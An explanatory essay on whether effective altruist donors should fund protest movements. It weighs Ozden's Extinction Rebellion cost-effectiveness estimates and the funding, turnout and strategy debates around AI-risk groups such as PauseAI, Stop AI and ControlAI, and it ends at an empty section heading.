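# Whether effective altruists should fund protest and grassroots advocacy, including on AI risk

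## The funding question and the groups it concerns

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose members try to find and fund the ways of helping others that do the most good for a given amount of money or time. It first favoured charities whose results could be counted, such as distributors of malaria nets. Its larger donors now also spend heavily on reducing risks that could kill a great many people, including the risk that companies build AI systems nobody can control. Protest movements have received very little of this money. James Ozden, founder of the research group Social Change Lab, and others have argued since 2021 that this is a mistake. PauseAI, a network that campaigns for a halt to the most advanced AI development, has extended the argument to AI.

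The dispute is about how much good an additional grant to a protest group would do compared with the same sum spent elsewhere. Someone can believe that protest has changed history and that companies ought to pause AI development, and still decide that the next $100,000 would achieve more at another organisation.

### How EA funders compare grants

EA funders commonly compare causes by importance, tractability and neglectedness. Importance is the good that comes from solving a given share of a problem. Tractability is the share of the problem that a given percentage increase in resources would solve. Neglectedness is the percentage increase that one extra dollar represents. Multiplied together, they give the quantity a donor cares about:

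good per extra dollar = (good ÷ share of problem solved) × (share solved ÷ % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources ÷ extra dollar)

EA funders like fields with little funding because a million dollars doubles spending in a field that spends a million a year, but adds only 0.1% in a field that spends a billion. But a field can also have little funding because money achieves nothing there, in which case the tractability term is close to zero and lowers the whole product.

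For a single grant, funders ask about counterfactual impact, meaning the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the group or the money. They also ask about the marginal grant, meaning the next one, because its effect can differ greatly from the average effect of past spending. It may achieve less if the group's early results came from unpaid enthusiasts whose work salaried staff cannot repeat, or more if earlier money already covered the setup costs.

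Protest is hard to assess by these tests because nobody can rerun a company's decision without the campaign, whereas a researcher can compare villages with and without malaria nets. In August 2025 PauseAI's British branch published an open letter, signed by more than 60 politicians, accusing Google DeepMind of breaking its safety commitments. DeepMind had not let the UK's AI Security Institute test its Gemini 2.5 Pro model before release. *One year of PauseAI UK* (2026) points out that Google gave the institute early access to Gemini 3 Pro a couple of months after the letter. The timing suggests the letter may have helped, but how much depends on what Google would have done anyway, and outsiders can only guess at that. It is even harder to credit one group in an American example. PauseAI wrote in its newsletter that its volunteers, among others, had pressed senators to strike a ten-year moratorium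 on state AI laws from a budget bill, which the Senate did by 99 votes to 1. With that margin, no single group can have decided the final vote, though any of them may have mattered earlier.

Timing makes protest even harder for donors to evaluate. In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, PauseAI's appeal for money, da Rui and Fournes argue partly that a shocking event will briefly make the politically impossible possible, and that only a movement already in place can use the opening. On that view, a donor pays for years of preparation and sees few measurable results until the event comes. EA funders do accept such bets under what they call hits-based giving, which means funding many projects that are likely to fail because a few large successes could justify the total spending. Uncertainty alone therefore does not rule out funding protest, but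 a donor still needs some idea of how large a success would be and how likely it is.

Da Rui and Fournes also list "crowding out" among the ways PauseAI could do harm, meaning it might absorb money that would do more good elsewhere. They concede that this is hard to observe directly, so they propose checking instead whether PauseAI's donations come from the same pool that pays for other valuable AI safety work.

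### Insiders, organisers and lawbreakers

The usual rival for the money is insider policy work, also called the inside game: seeking change through briefings, drafting, expert advice and jobs in government or companies. Grassroots advocacy means organising ordinary citizens to press for change by protest, letters, calls or meetings with representatives. ControlAI, an offshoot of the AI start-up Conjecture, is towards the insider end. It holds no demonstrations, and its most notable success is getting British MPs and peers to sign a statement on AI's extinction risk, according to Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI* (2025). (Transformer is an AI news publication whose main funder, Coefficient Giving, is also the largest funder of AI safety work.)

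In practice the two kinds of work overlap. PauseAI's German chapter has briefed more than 40 members of the Bundestag, and the British chapter wrote a memo that went to every MP before a parliamentary debate on AI safety in December 2025. A grant to PauseAI therefore also funds some insider work.

Marches, petitions and vigils are normally legal forms of protest. Civil disobedience means breaking a law openly and without violence, for instance by blocking a doorway and waiting for the police. The AI groups have split over whether to use it.

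**PauseAI** is the international network. Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch entrepreneur, started it on the chat platform Discord in May 2023, two months after the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit focused on risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter calling for a pause in training the largest models. Maxime Fournes, who had spent about ten years working in deep learning, has run it as chief executive since a change of leadership in December 2025. PauseAI demands a pause on advanced general-purpose AI under a binding international treaty. It holds demonstrations, runs training conferences for volunteers, and offers a tool that lets supporters email a representative in under a minute. It requires nonviolence and promises to publicly disown any group that advocates violence. Da Rui and Fournes describe its protests as a way to show politicians the size and seriousness of a constituency,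 meaning an organised body of voters who visibly care about the issue, and they are keen for PauseAI not to be seen as a group of rebels.

**PauseAI UK** belongs to that network and is directed by Joseph Miller, an AI safety researcher. It wants an international agency to decide when developers may safely build more powerful systems. In the shorter term, it is campaigning for a British law on developers' liability for harm. It deliberately keeps a measured tone and describes its commitment to nonviolence as absolute.

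**PauseAI US** is a separate organisation that works with the other PauseAI groups only informally. Its leader is Holly Elmore, a former animal welfare activist. Its message is that nobody should build powerful AI before knowing how to keep it safe. Its development director, Alvaro Cuba, said it had three employees in mid-2026, and a colleague said its top priority was getting volunteers into meetings with congressional offices in their home districts. It too commits to nonviolence and obeying the law. The legal separation may not help donors much. One commenter on da Rui and Fournes's appeal pointed out that as long as the groups share a name, the public will credit or blame each for what the other does.

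Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter founded **Stop AI** in 2024 because, according to PauseAI, its leaders would not let them take illegal direct action. Stop AI's members want a permanent ban on artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people in all areas), while PauseAI asks for a pause. In February 2025 police arrested three members, including Reichstadter, for blocking the doors of OpenAI's offices. In November 2025 OpenAI locked down its offices after reported threats from a person with links to the group. Stop AI said that a senior member had allegedly renounced nonviolence and assaulted a colleague. It denounced him and said it had warned the authorities and the AI companies. PauseAI US responded that it had not worked with Stop AI since Stop AI was founded, though Transformer notes that PauseAI had organised a protest with the senior member the year before.

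Reichstadter was also one of three people who went on hunger strike outside AI companies in September 2025. He sat outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco, while Michaël Trazzi and Denys Sheremet fasted outside Google DeepMind's in London. A hunger strike on a pavement can be legal and needs almost no money or people, which makes it an awkward case in a debate about grants. A month later, PauseAI UK held a screening in the British Parliament of a documentary by Trazzi about a failed Californian AI safety bill.

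**Stop the AI Race** is a separate group, despite the similar name. One of its organisers, Max Blair, spoke at an October 2026 rally outside OpenAI's headquarters calling for a freeze on AI development. KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now’* (2026) covered the rally.

### The money

PauseAI's budget is small by any standard. In mid-2026 da Rui and Fournes reported that it had run on less than $600,000 since 2023, across more than 15 countries, and that its funds would last only until October 2026. They set out what different sums would buy:

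| Yearly budget | What PauseAI said it would pay for |
| --- | --- |
| $300,000 | Survival: the executive team and two volunteer conferences a year |
| About $1 million | Directors for operations, policy and fundraising, two new regional organisers, seed money for chapters, expansion into Asia |
| About $3.5 million | Five regional organisers, senior public affairs staff, a content team, first paid campaigns, roughly ten times the support for chapters |

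These are very different marginal grants. The first $300,000 preserves whatever value the network already has, provided no other donor would have stepped in. The value of the next $700,000 depends on what the new staff do. Part of the top tier would fund public affairs work of a kind that insider groups already do.

The British branch had an earlier deadline. It costs about £100,000 a year, and the global organisation could pay for it only until the end of June 2026. A month before that date, a public appeal had raised about £5,000 from individuals.

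Both deadlines passed and the network kept going. PauseAI UK marched in November, and the Swedish chapter held a rally on 5 December. These events are weak evidence about the central office's finances, since national chapters are now supposed to raise their own money. The wider funding shortage also continued. On 25 November, Gates (2026), in *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*, described grassroots groups as very underfunded compared with the rest of AI safety and called for more money within weeks rather than months. Gates founded one such group, Humans in Control, so this is an informed advocate's view.

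Some EA-linked money has reached protest groups. In 2023 Lightspeed Grants, a quick-turnaround grant programme, and several small donors paid Elmore to work full-time on advocacy, including protests. As far as Elmore knew at the time, no other EA-linked money had gone to public advocacy on AI safety. Grantable's *Pauseai Us*, a summary of American tax filings, lists $100,000 in 2024 from the charity behind Manifund, an open funding platform popular with effective altruists. The Future of Life Institute, which shares EA's worry about AI but is not an EA organisation, has also funded PauseAI. Its *PauseAI US* (2026), a grant notice dated 12 May, lists $200,000 for Elmore's group.

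By comparison, the *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026) estimates that Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) gave about $400 million to AI safety in 2025 and may give $1 billion in 2026. The 2025 figure is 2,000 times what PauseAI spends in an average year, about $200,000. The $400 million covers technical research as well as policy, but even if only a tenth of it went to policy, that would be 200 times PauseAI's yearly spending. Fournes offered a closer comparison in the discussion under the appeal, putting ControlAI's budget at roughly ten times PauseAI's. Protest is therefore about as neglected as anything in AI safety could be, and the disagreement is over whether it is tractable.

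### The crowds of 2026

Until recently there was not much of a movement to fund. Two people attended PauseAI UK's first protest in 2023, and two years later the branch's record attendance was still under 50 (Foot, 2026, *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI*).

On 28 February 2026 about 300 people marched past the London offices of OpenAI, Google and Meta. PauseAI (2026) put the number at "more than 300" in its press release, and the Turkish news agency Anadolu later gave the same figure in *Rreziku i zhdukjes njerëzore* (2026). PauseAI UK organised the march with Pull the Plug, a group concerned with the harms AI already causes. It estimated that the two groups turned out in equal numbers, so PauseAI's own turnout was probably nearer 150. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* (2026) reported that Fournes told the crowd they did not agree on everything. Da Rui and Fournes later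 wrote that, at an assembly after the march, people who had come over present-day harms converged on the demand for a pause. Someone who had sat at one of the tables replied that nobody seemed to change their mind, and that the organisers had agreed the demand beforehand. Donors should probably discount PauseAI's accounts of its own influence a little, but not its headcount.

Interest grew sharply in September, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning that AI could cause human extinction. Within days, tens of thousands of people had signed up to PauseAI UK's campaign, Foot reported. The branch protested at the gates of Downing Street on 15 September.

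The largest coordinated action in the United States was a national walkout that Irreplaceable called for 20 October to demand a freeze on AI development. Climate activists, civil rights leaders and national labour unions had launched Irreplaceable only that August. Activists rallied across 50 cities and college campuses, but KQED counted about two dozen people outside OpenAI in San Francisco, so the number of sites is a poor guide to turnout. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* (2026) lists 18 partner groups, including National Nurses United, the Sunrise Movement, Public Citizen, the Women's March, Stop the AI Race and Humans in Control, but not PauseAI US. One protester in San Francisco had a placard calling for water for people instead of data centres, a different concern from the extinction risk that EA donors have in mind.

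PauseAI UK marched again in London on 21 November. Anadolu, which interviewed several marchers, reported "hundreds", while Mills (2026), in *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*, gave about 1,000 without citing a source. Several hundred is the safer figure. On 5 December, the climate group Extinction Rebellion and Pull the Plug brought hundreds to a separate London march. Several hundred people joined the Swedish chapter's rally in Stockholm that day, according to Techkoll's *Flera hundra demonstrerade i Stockholm för paus i AI-utvecklingen* (2026), which relayed a report from the news site Omni.

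PauseAI UK had estimated in the spring that its protests were doubling in size about every seven months. At that rate, a turnout of 300 in February would grow to roughly 700 by late November, which is consistent with both reports. So although tens of thousands of people signed up in September, turnout seems to have stayed near the earlier trend. *One year of PauseAI UK* describes progress in AI as the main source of new recruits, and the branch's job as turning existing concern into coordinated action. If that is right, public worry would have grown without a grant, and a donor should not credit the grant with that growth. The grant would pay for organisers to get some of the people who signed up in September to a march or into an MP's office.

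## The general case for funding protest movements

Ozden made the general case in 2021, two years before PauseAI existed. He had spent two and a half years working for Animal Rebellion and for Extinction Rebellion (XR), the British climate group it grew out of, which is known for blocking roads and inviting arrest. He disclosed this at the start and warned readers to expect some motivated reasoning. He argued that EA had given too little thought to civil resistance, meaning nonviolent pressure outside normal institutions, such as demonstrations, strikes and sit-ins. He thought the best groups using it might do more good per pound than the charities EA donors already supported.

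He asked for fairly little. He proposed about two person-years of research, which he gave a 30% chance of finding something more cost-effective than existing options. He also wanted funders to consider early grants of roughly £100,000 each to new social movement organisations, the formally organised groups within a wider movement. He ruled out funding XR or any other established group, and he did not propose moving £1 million or more of EA money into protest. The EA Infrastructure Fund paid for the first months of the research, which became Social Change Lab.

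### Why the first year matters most

Ozden argued that protest works mainly through public opinion. It draws coverage, more people come to care about the issue, and politicians who want to be re-elected respond. An extreme demand can also make other ambitious policies look moderate. XR wanted Britain to reach net zero (removing as much greenhouse gas as it emits) by 2025, which made a council's promise to do so by 2030 seem reasonable. Ozden saw protest as a complement to insider policy work, and most useful where a powerful industry, such as meat farming, already influences politicians.

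Ozden thought money mattered most before a group launches and in its first year. A group nobody has heard of can't crowdfund, and most foundations don't fund protest. So the founders plan in their spare time, and either take years or rush. He reckoned that six to eight committed people working full-time for a year could lay the groundwork. Activists often accept £12,000 to £20,000 a year, so £100,000 would just about pay for a small team.

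If the launch succeeds, the public takes over the funding. XR had raised about £1.03 million by May 2019 and spent only half of it, largely because more than £400,000 came in around its April protests. Ozden estimated that XR stopped being a good use of EA money around June 2019, less than a year after its launch.

Early funding might also shape what a group believes. Ozden gave the example of the climate movement's long hostility to nuclear power, which he thought had done real damage and become very hard to undo. A group that cared about evidence from the start might avoid a similar mistake.

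Most such groups will achieve little, so the case for funding them relies on hits-based giving. In *How effective are protests?* (2022), Ozden compared this approach to venture capital, with money spread across many movements that try different strategies. His XR estimate shows how large he thought a success could be.

### What XR achieved per pound

Ozden spent about 25 hours estimating what XR's British organisation had achieved between its launch in July 2018 and May 2019, by which time it had spent £503,513. The carbon estimates all follow roughly the same pattern:

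tonnes avoided per pound = (tonnes avoided by a policy change × attribution share) ÷ money spent

The attribution share is the fraction of the change that he credits to XR. The most important case is local councils. None had declared a climate emergency before XR launched, and by 2021 about 300 of 404 had. Of 238 councils that one analysis covered, 149 had net-zero dates of 2030 or sooner by September 2019, whereas the previous target had been 2050. Ozden gave XR between 10% and 50% of the credit, with 30% as his central figure. He then supposed that half of 180 councils would reach net zero by 2040, ten years ahead of the old date:

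30% × 10 years × yearly emissions of 90 councils ≈ 15.6 million tonnes

15.6 million tonnes ÷ £503,513 ≈ 31 tonnes per pound

Working backwards, the 90 councils' relevant emissions must come to about 5.2 million tonnes a year. With everything else fixed, the result rises and falls in proportion to the attribution share:

| Share credited to XR | Tonnes avoided | Tonnes per pound |
| --- | --- | --- |
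| 1% | 0.5 million | 1 |
| 5% | 2.6 million | 5 |
| 10% | 5.2 million | 10 |
| 30% | 15.6 million | 31 |
| 50% | 26 million | 52 |

Ozden compared XR with the Clean Air Task Force, an American non-profit that lobbies for low-carbon technology and was then the top EA recommendation on climate. He estimated its effectiveness at 1.09 tonnes per pound. On the council figures, XR would match that with only about 1% of the credit. Someone who finds 30% absurd would have to lower it below about 1%, or dispute another part of the calculation, to conclude that the Clean Air Task Force did better per pound.

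Other parts of Ozden's estimate are also open to dispute. His range for the councils runs from 0.23 to 340 tonnes per pound, a factor of nearly 1,500, but his range of attribution shares accounts for only a factor of five. Much of the rest comes from uncertainty about what councils control. Britain's Committee on Climate Change estimated that they directly cause 2–5% of the emissions in their areas and strongly influence another third. The ten-year figure also looks too high. A council that cuts its emissions in a straight line to zero by 2040 instead of 2050 saves five years' worth of its starting emissions, not ten. If the 5.2 million tonnes refers to starting emissions, that correction alone halves the result.

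Ozden made two more carbon estimates and one of public spending:

| Policy change | Low | Central | High |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Councils' net-zero dates | 0.2 | 31 | 340 |
| Britain's 2035 target for cutting emissions | 0.1 | 1.7 | 4.3 |
| Earlier adoption of the national 2050 target | 0 | 6 | 24 |
| Clean Air Task Force, for comparison | 0.31 | 1.09 | 3.88 |
| Government climate finance (pounds raised per pound spent) | 8 | 77 | 387 |

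For the 2035 target, he credited XR with 1–10% of an extra cut equal to 4% of Britain's 1990 emissions. For the 2050 target, he assumed a 5% chance that Britain would have reached net zero two years late without XR. For the spending figure, he credited XR with 1% of a £3.87 billion rise in international climate finance, although he acknowledged that XR hardly ever campaigned on the subject.

His headline estimate for XR was 16 tonnes per pound, 12 times as good as the Clean Air Task Force, with a 90% confidence interval from 0.4 to 32 times. These figures are slightly inconsistent, since 16 is nearly 15 times the Task Force's 1.09 tonnes per pound. The simple average of his three carbon estimates is 12.9 tonnes, which does give 12 times, and his 2022 article in the Stanford Social Innovation Review used 13 tonnes. The councils account for four-fifths of that average. Without them, XR would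 still be about 3.5 times as good as the Task Force.

Later in 2022, Social Change Lab lowered the median to 8 tonnes per pound, with a range of 0.1 to 71, and called this its most uncertain finding. The new median is still about seven times Ozden's figure for the Clean Air Task Force, though the bottom of the range is well below that figure.

Giving Green (2021), a climate charity evaluator, separately reached a similar estimate, calculating that American climate activism could avoid a tonne of emissions for $0.15, or more than six tonnes per dollar. But it also cited a range of $0.03 to $5.50 per tonne for the Clean Air Task Force. The low end is 33 tonnes per dollar, better than Ozden's median for XR, so the comparison charity's cost-effectiveness is uncertain too. Giving Green also modelled a worst case in which activism adds a tonne of emissions for every $1.04 spent, though it thought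 this highly unlikely. None of Ozden's low cases includes an increase in emissions. One commenter thought it overconfident to be more than 95% sure that XR had reduced emissions at all.

### Guesses, waves and pledges

Critics questioned the attribution shares, and one said the results relied too heavily on guesswork to be useful. Ozden replied that he would not move tens of millions of pounds on this evidence, but he thought it was enough to justify more research. He had already lowered his shares several times after feedback. Two civil servants had told him that XR made government climate policy more ambitious, although neither had worked directly on the policies in his estimate. According to one anecdote he heard, the business department commissioned an internal report on reaching net zero by 2025 after the April 2019 protests, when XR was the only group demanding that date. This is good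 evidence that XR had officials' attention, but it doesn't help much in choosing between a share of 30% and one of 3%.

Ozden put more weight on the fact that four separate estimates all favoured XR. Their agreement is less reassuring because they aren't really independent. All four use the same spending figure, and the same person chose the attribution shares, so if he was too generous to XR in one estimate, he was probably too generous in the others.

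XR may also have benefited from a rise in public concern that it did not cause. Greta Thunberg began her school strike in August 2018. In October the UN's climate panel warned that the world had about 12 years to act, and XR held its first public actions that autumn. Ozden replied that XR drew 1,000 people in October and 5,000 in November, before the school strikes became a mass movement in January 2019, and that XR gave adults something to join. He also pointed out that places with strong XR groups, such as Bristol and London, made early pledges, but he conceded that greener places would produce both more activists and greener councils. One of the first two council pledges, both made in November 2018, came before XR's big protest that month. XR probably added to public concern, but the timing can't show how much.

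The commenter who had complained of guesswork also doubted that making a pledge a year or two earlier brings emissions cuts forward by the same amount, and said the effect could easily be zero. Ozden agreed that the link was unclear and called the 2050 estimate one of his weaker ones. He was most confident in the council estimate, but it also converts pledges into tonnes of emissions avoided and accounts for most of the headline figure, so relying on it doesn't answer the objection.

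He left unpaid labour out of the costs. He argued that most volunteers had between two and 20 hours a week to give, lacked the skills for technical policy work, and in many cases would not otherwise have done anything about the climate. This is plausible for most of them, but the value of their time could be large. If 1,000 volunteers gave five hours a week for 40 weeks, their time would be worth £2 million at £10 an hour, four times what XR spent. Including it would lower the estimate from 16 tonnes per pound to about three. How much of the £2 million to count depends on what the volunteers gave up to take part.

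### The odds of another XR

The estimate is for the average pound XR spent, while the Clean Air Task Force figure is meant to be for the next pound. One commenter thought this made the comparison misleading, since 10% more money would surely not have made XR 10% more effective. Ozden's proposal partly avoids the problem, because a founding grant might create a whole organisation. But the group's achievements count as an effect of the grant only if the group would not have started without it, and XR started without EA's help.

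Another limitation is that Ozden chose XR after it had succeeded, and his caveats included the possibility that it was an outlier. A commenter with a background in history thought a 0.1% success rate was plausible for would-be movements, but that anything above 1% was implausible. Ozden replied that the chance of reaching XR's scale was probably between 0.1% and 1%. He put the chance of creating something like Animal Rebellion closer to 10%, and guessed that Animal Rebellion had been 1–10% as successful as XR.

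Ozden's estimate can be adjusted for those odds. At 16 tonnes per pound, XR avoided about 8 million tonnes. A £100,000 grant with a 0.1–1% chance of repeating that would avoid 8,000 to 80,000 tonnes on average, and the 10% chance of a much smaller success adds the same amount. The total is 0.16 to 1.6 tonnes per pound, compared with 1.09 for the Clean Air Task Force. Using the 2022 median would halve both ends of that range. So on Ozden's numbers, the twelvefold advantage disappears when the donor has to choose a group before it launches.

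This rough calculation understates the benefits by leaving out XR's influence abroad and on later policy, which Ozden considered significant, and overstates them by giving the founding grant all the credit for what the group later does with other people's money. Still, it shows why hits-based giving is hard to do here on a small scale. A million pounds, the amount Ozden said he was not asking for, would fund ten grants, with a 1% to 10% chance of producing even one group like XR.

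A funder could do better by identifying movements that are likely to succeed. In the *Stanford Social Innovation Review*, Ozden suggested looking for a clear purpose, a worked-out strategy, rules for making decisions, plans for rapid growth, and a mix of supporters with a unified message. But funders may not be able to predict success this way. Someone from Giving Green told Ozden that the organization had struggled to find American climate groups to recommend, and he replied that predicting which movements will succeed was one of the hardest questions to resolve.

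### Reputation and secrecy

XR was famous but not well liked. A commenter cited a YouGov list of British charities and campaign groups on which 38% of people said they disliked XR, making it the second most disliked after the far-right English Defence League. Ozden accepted that he should have written "fame" rather than "popularity". What counted, in his view, was support for climate action, and YouGov's polling showed concern about the environment rising around the time of the protests. The commenter found that fairly compelling. (The academic studies Ozden cites, and Social Change Lab's own polls, belong with the wider evidence on what protest does.)

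The same commenter worried that endorsing XR publicly at its height could have damaged EA's reputation, because XR was divisive and careless with evidence. Ozden agreed that the risk was significant, and said he had always assumed any support would be behind the scenes. Another commenter objected that secret funding could do more harm if it came out, by feeding conspiracy theories, and that EA ought to be open and cooperative in any case. This seems right, and a funder unwilling to be named as a group's backer probably shouldn't fund it. Ozden later suggested that donors worried about legal or public relations risks could instead fund research or movement infrastructure, such as training and incubators.

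### Starting a movement or steering one

A commenter asked Ozden whether organisers can start a movement on any cause they choose, or whether movements grow out of social pressures that organisers can at best steer. In the second case, the commenter suggested, EAs should pick a cause that is about to become popular and found a group to work on it. Ozden wasn't sure. He thought popular concern and movements reinforce each other, and he liked the idea of steering, especially on pandemic preparedness and animal welfare, where he believed interest was growing quickly.

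A grant's value depends on whether organisers can start a movement at will or only steer one that would have come anyway. If they can start one, the first grant may deserve credit for much of what follows. If they can only steer, the grant's value lies in how it changes the movement's demands. That change could still matter a lot. The climate movement's opposition to nuclear power is again the obvious example.

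Another commenter noticed a tension in Ozden's case. Ozden said movements are easy to start because they need only a few people and little specialist knowledge, but he also argued that nobody could have replaced XR because its founders had a rare mix of skills. If starting a movement is easy, somebody will probably do it without EA's money once the time is right. If it takes rare people, £100,000 won't produce them, though it might let them give up their other jobs. Ozden's proposal is stronger if founders are rare, but then the hard part is finding them.

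The commenter also wondered whether a movement can grow large while staying careful about evidence, since exaggeration and anger attract people. Ozden admitted a tension between the slogans that spread and the nuance EA prefers, and had no clear answer.

### Ozden's later doubts

In 2022 Ozden was still telling philanthropists that protest movements were underfunded, noting that XR's global organisation had an income of about £750,000 a year, against roughly £75 million for Greenpeace International. Johannes Ackva, who works on climate philanthropy, replied that a group with less money than others is not necessarily underfunded, because it may not be able to do much more with extra money. Ozden accepted the distinction but said that XR had at one point run out of money and lost 200 paid volunteers. If so, a grant could have kept experienced organisers in place. The shortfall would also count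 against his earlier view that a successful group can fund itself after launch.

He had become more cautious about recommending groups. In *How effective are protests?*, he wrote that he saw no obviously excellent groups in climate or animal advocacy that combined high impact with a clear need for money that nobody else would supply. He preferred funding movement infrastructure and research, which he considered safer.

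Later that year, when asked whether he still thought climate protest was worth funding, he said that disruptive protest had become less useful in Britain than three or four years earlier, because most people were already concerned. He saw more room for campaigns against particular policies, such as allowing new oil and gas fields, and for raising awareness in places like Eastern Europe. He told Social Change Lab's readers that even "given a magical button", he was unsure whether he would start more climate groups in the UK.

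## The dispute over AI risk: a public movement or insider policy work

Elmore made the case for public advocacy on AI in 2023, when most people in AI safety were doing technical research or quietly seeking influence in governments and AI companies. She thought this focus was a historical accident. Before ChatGPT, the public treated dangerous AI as science fiction, so only specialists would listen. By August 2023, polls found that 76% of American adults worried about extinction risks from machine intelligence and 58% supported a six-month pause. She argued that the field hadn't adjusted to this shift in public opinion.

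Elmore's model was animal welfare, where she had worked before. The Humane League, known for getting food companies to sign welfare pledges, also holds protests. More radical groups might break into a factory farm at night and film it, which makes a pledge look attractive to a company by comparison. Elmore expected a campaign for a pause to help insiders similarly by making a licensing law look moderate, so the campaign could do good even without a pause. It would also attract people who would never have done alignment research (work on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend). This matters to donors because recruiting such people would take little away from the rest of the field.

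Her biggest worry was partisanship. She wrote that if Donald Trump took up the slogan "Pause AI", his opponents would turn against the idea overnight. But she expected politicians to polarise over AI whatever advocates did. She also conceded that a pause could backfire if it limited computing power while training methods kept improving, since the next big training run might then produce a sudden jump in ability.

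*An Activist View of AI Governance*, a 2025 series by the director of the Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group that was short of funds, estimated how neglected advocacy is relative to research. Using public websites and LinkedIn pages, the director counted the equivalent of 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates working on American AI governance, a ratio of 3.6 to one. The ratio was still nearly three to one after allowing for researchers who do some advocacy. The series compares researchers to surveyors, who are useful to a crew of a thousand builders but a waste of labour in a crew of two. However, the count of advocates included people with titles such as "government relations associate". Much of what they do is insider work, so the ratio supports hiring lobbyists at least as much as organising marches.

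### Politicians who agree and do nothing

Da Rui and Fournes think policy experts already make the argument well. They describe an imaginary member of the European Parliament who hears an excellent briefing on AI risk, more or less believes it, and does nothing, because acting would mean fighting an industry her government is courting and her voters write to her about other things. In the real example behind the story, the MEP Saskia Bricmont agreed with PauseAI's position at the group's conference in the European Parliament in February 2026, but asked for more public support. Her request fits the theory, although politicians also ask for public support to put campaigners off politely.

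A constituency would offer politicians votes and some protection from blame. Fournes, who once worked in quantitative finance, compares politicians to fund managers, who keep their clients if they lose money along with everyone else but not if they lose it alone. On this view, voters' letters needn't be eloquent, because they only have to show that many people care enough to write. PauseAI's one-minute email tool fits poorly with this reasoning, since a message that takes a minute shows much less commitment than one that takes an evening.

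Da Rui and Fournes think a pause needs five things:

- a public mandate that makes signing a treaty politically rewarding
- enough agreement among elites that pausing is the responsible position
- political will in several major powers, so that refusing becomes unattractive
- a technical and legal framework ready to use
- the capacity to turn a sudden crisis into political action

PauseAI offers to help with the mandate, the political will and the response to a crisis, and leaves the rest mostly to experts and policy organisations. A pause that needs all five conditions is unlikely. If each had an independent 50% chance, all five would come together about 3% of the time, and a grant that raised one of them to 60% would add 0.6 percentage points. The conditions aren't independent, since a public mandate should make governments more willing, and a small change could still be worth a lot if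 a pause prevents extinction. But a donor may be more persuaded by PauseAI's claim that an organised constituency would help any serious safety law. PauseAI concedes that countries agreed to earlier moratoria, such as the one on human cloning, without a strong constituency, but thinks AI needs one because the incentives to continue are so much stronger.

Da Rui and Fournes take their division of labour from the movement strategist Bill Moyer, who thought lasting movements need people in four roles. Citizens understand the problem and treat concern about it as normal. Reformers work inside institutions, as ControlAI does. Rebels force the issue onto the agenda through defiance. Change agents, the role PauseAI claims, organise citizens into a lasting force. Da Rui and Fournes call the scheme a rule of thumb. It explains why they see insider groups as partners, but it doesn't help funders decide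 which role to fund next.

In *AI is on the march*, Social Change Lab's Rogers, Ostarek and Nadel (2025) described a civil society response that was small, concentrated in richer countries, and split between people worried about present harms and people worried about extinction. They thought social movements might suit a technology that changes so fast and unpredictably. A colleague's article in Waging Nonviolence, *Where is the AI safety movement?* (2025), listed what a movement needs to take off: shared grievances, a trigger event, leaders with a compelling story, resources and political openings. A donor can supply the resources directly but has much less control over the others.

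### The case against building a movement

Anton Leicht's *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (2025) makes the fullest case against this plan. Leicht, a researcher and writer on AI policy, accepts that the public broadly supports regulating AI, but he objects to advocates and funders deliberately building a movement out of that support.

He expects such a movement to drift. Most people who worry about AI are thinking about jobs, the environment or the power of tech companies, so organisers would have to recruit on those issues. The policies that would reduce extinction risk also keep changing with the technology. A movement formed to stop AI at GPT-4's level would now have an unworkable demand. Members often see a change of goal as betrayal, and they have no statistic comparable to road deaths for judging whether the danger is falling.

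PauseAI's experience partly supports his view. In the discussion under da Rui and Fournes's appeal, a director of PauseAI Australia estimated that about half of those who join care much less about extinction than about other problems with AI. But the Australian group says it always brings conversations with politicians and journalists back to extinction. The global organisation can withdraw its brand from a chapter that strays, although in mid-2026 it was still taking control of the chapters' web domains and social media channels. The demand for a treaty to pause advanced AI may also hold up longer than a demand for a fixed limit on computing power, at least until negotiators have to define "advanced".

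Leicht also thinks organised support could devalue the support that already exists. A politician who hears from 5,000 worried voters cares less about their votes than about the millions of others who may share their worry. If a foundation paid to organise the callers, she learns much less from them about what the public thinks, and opponents can dismiss everyone else's concern as fake too. He says senior officials in the Trump administration already watch where AI safety money goes. If he is right, an EA donor's grant could weaken the signal it pays for. The argument has less force where members pay their own way, as more than a hundred do in PauseAI's French chapter.

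Leicht prefers narrow groups that can credibly speak for particular people, such as artists or workers. His example is Encode, a youth advocacy group that has worked on laws against child sexual abuse material. He advises AI safety funders to distance themselves clearly from movement-building.

Others fear that companies or governments would hijack a popular movement's demands. One commenter on the PauseAI appeal relayed the worry that this could entrench the leading AI companies or leave China alone in the lead, and that private diplomacy would be harder to hijack. Another replied that any attempt at regulation carries the same risk. *The current AI strategic landscape*, an essay by a long-time campaigner on inequality and emissions, is more pessimistic about partisanship than Elmore was. It warns of serious trouble if AI becomes a left-right issue, and says this is already happening.

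Public advocacy can also put insiders' access at risk. The head of CeSIA, a French AI safety think tank, writes in *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026) that technical and diplomatic bodies invite CeSIA partly because they see it as a serious organisation, and that pure advocacy groups can get only so far with those bodies. But protecting access can lead organisations to say less about risks. CeSIA removed the page on risks from its website to look more institutional, which its head now regrets. Separately, about ten organisations, most of which had signed a public call for limits on AI, drafted a joint submission to an international consultation, and the draft named no specific risk. CeSIA declined to sign it.

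### What the largest funder has said

Staff at Coefficient Giving have become more favourable to policy work over time. Luke Muehlhauser wrote in 2021 that there was no consensus on how best to respond to AI, but by 2023 he tentatively thought certain policies would help. In 2026 his colleague Asya Bergal argued that many people joining research organisations would do more good in capacity-building, which brings people into the field and supports them. Neither argument is for or against protest.

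Elmore has a harsher explanation for why the funder didn't back a pause. She alleges that in 2023 it gave her nonsensical reasons for not exploring one, that it lied to her, and that it was serving Anthropic's interests. In her post making these claims, she offered no evidence about its motives. One reader replied that a funder may turn a group down because it strongly opposes the group or because the group falls just short of its bar.

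### What each side has won

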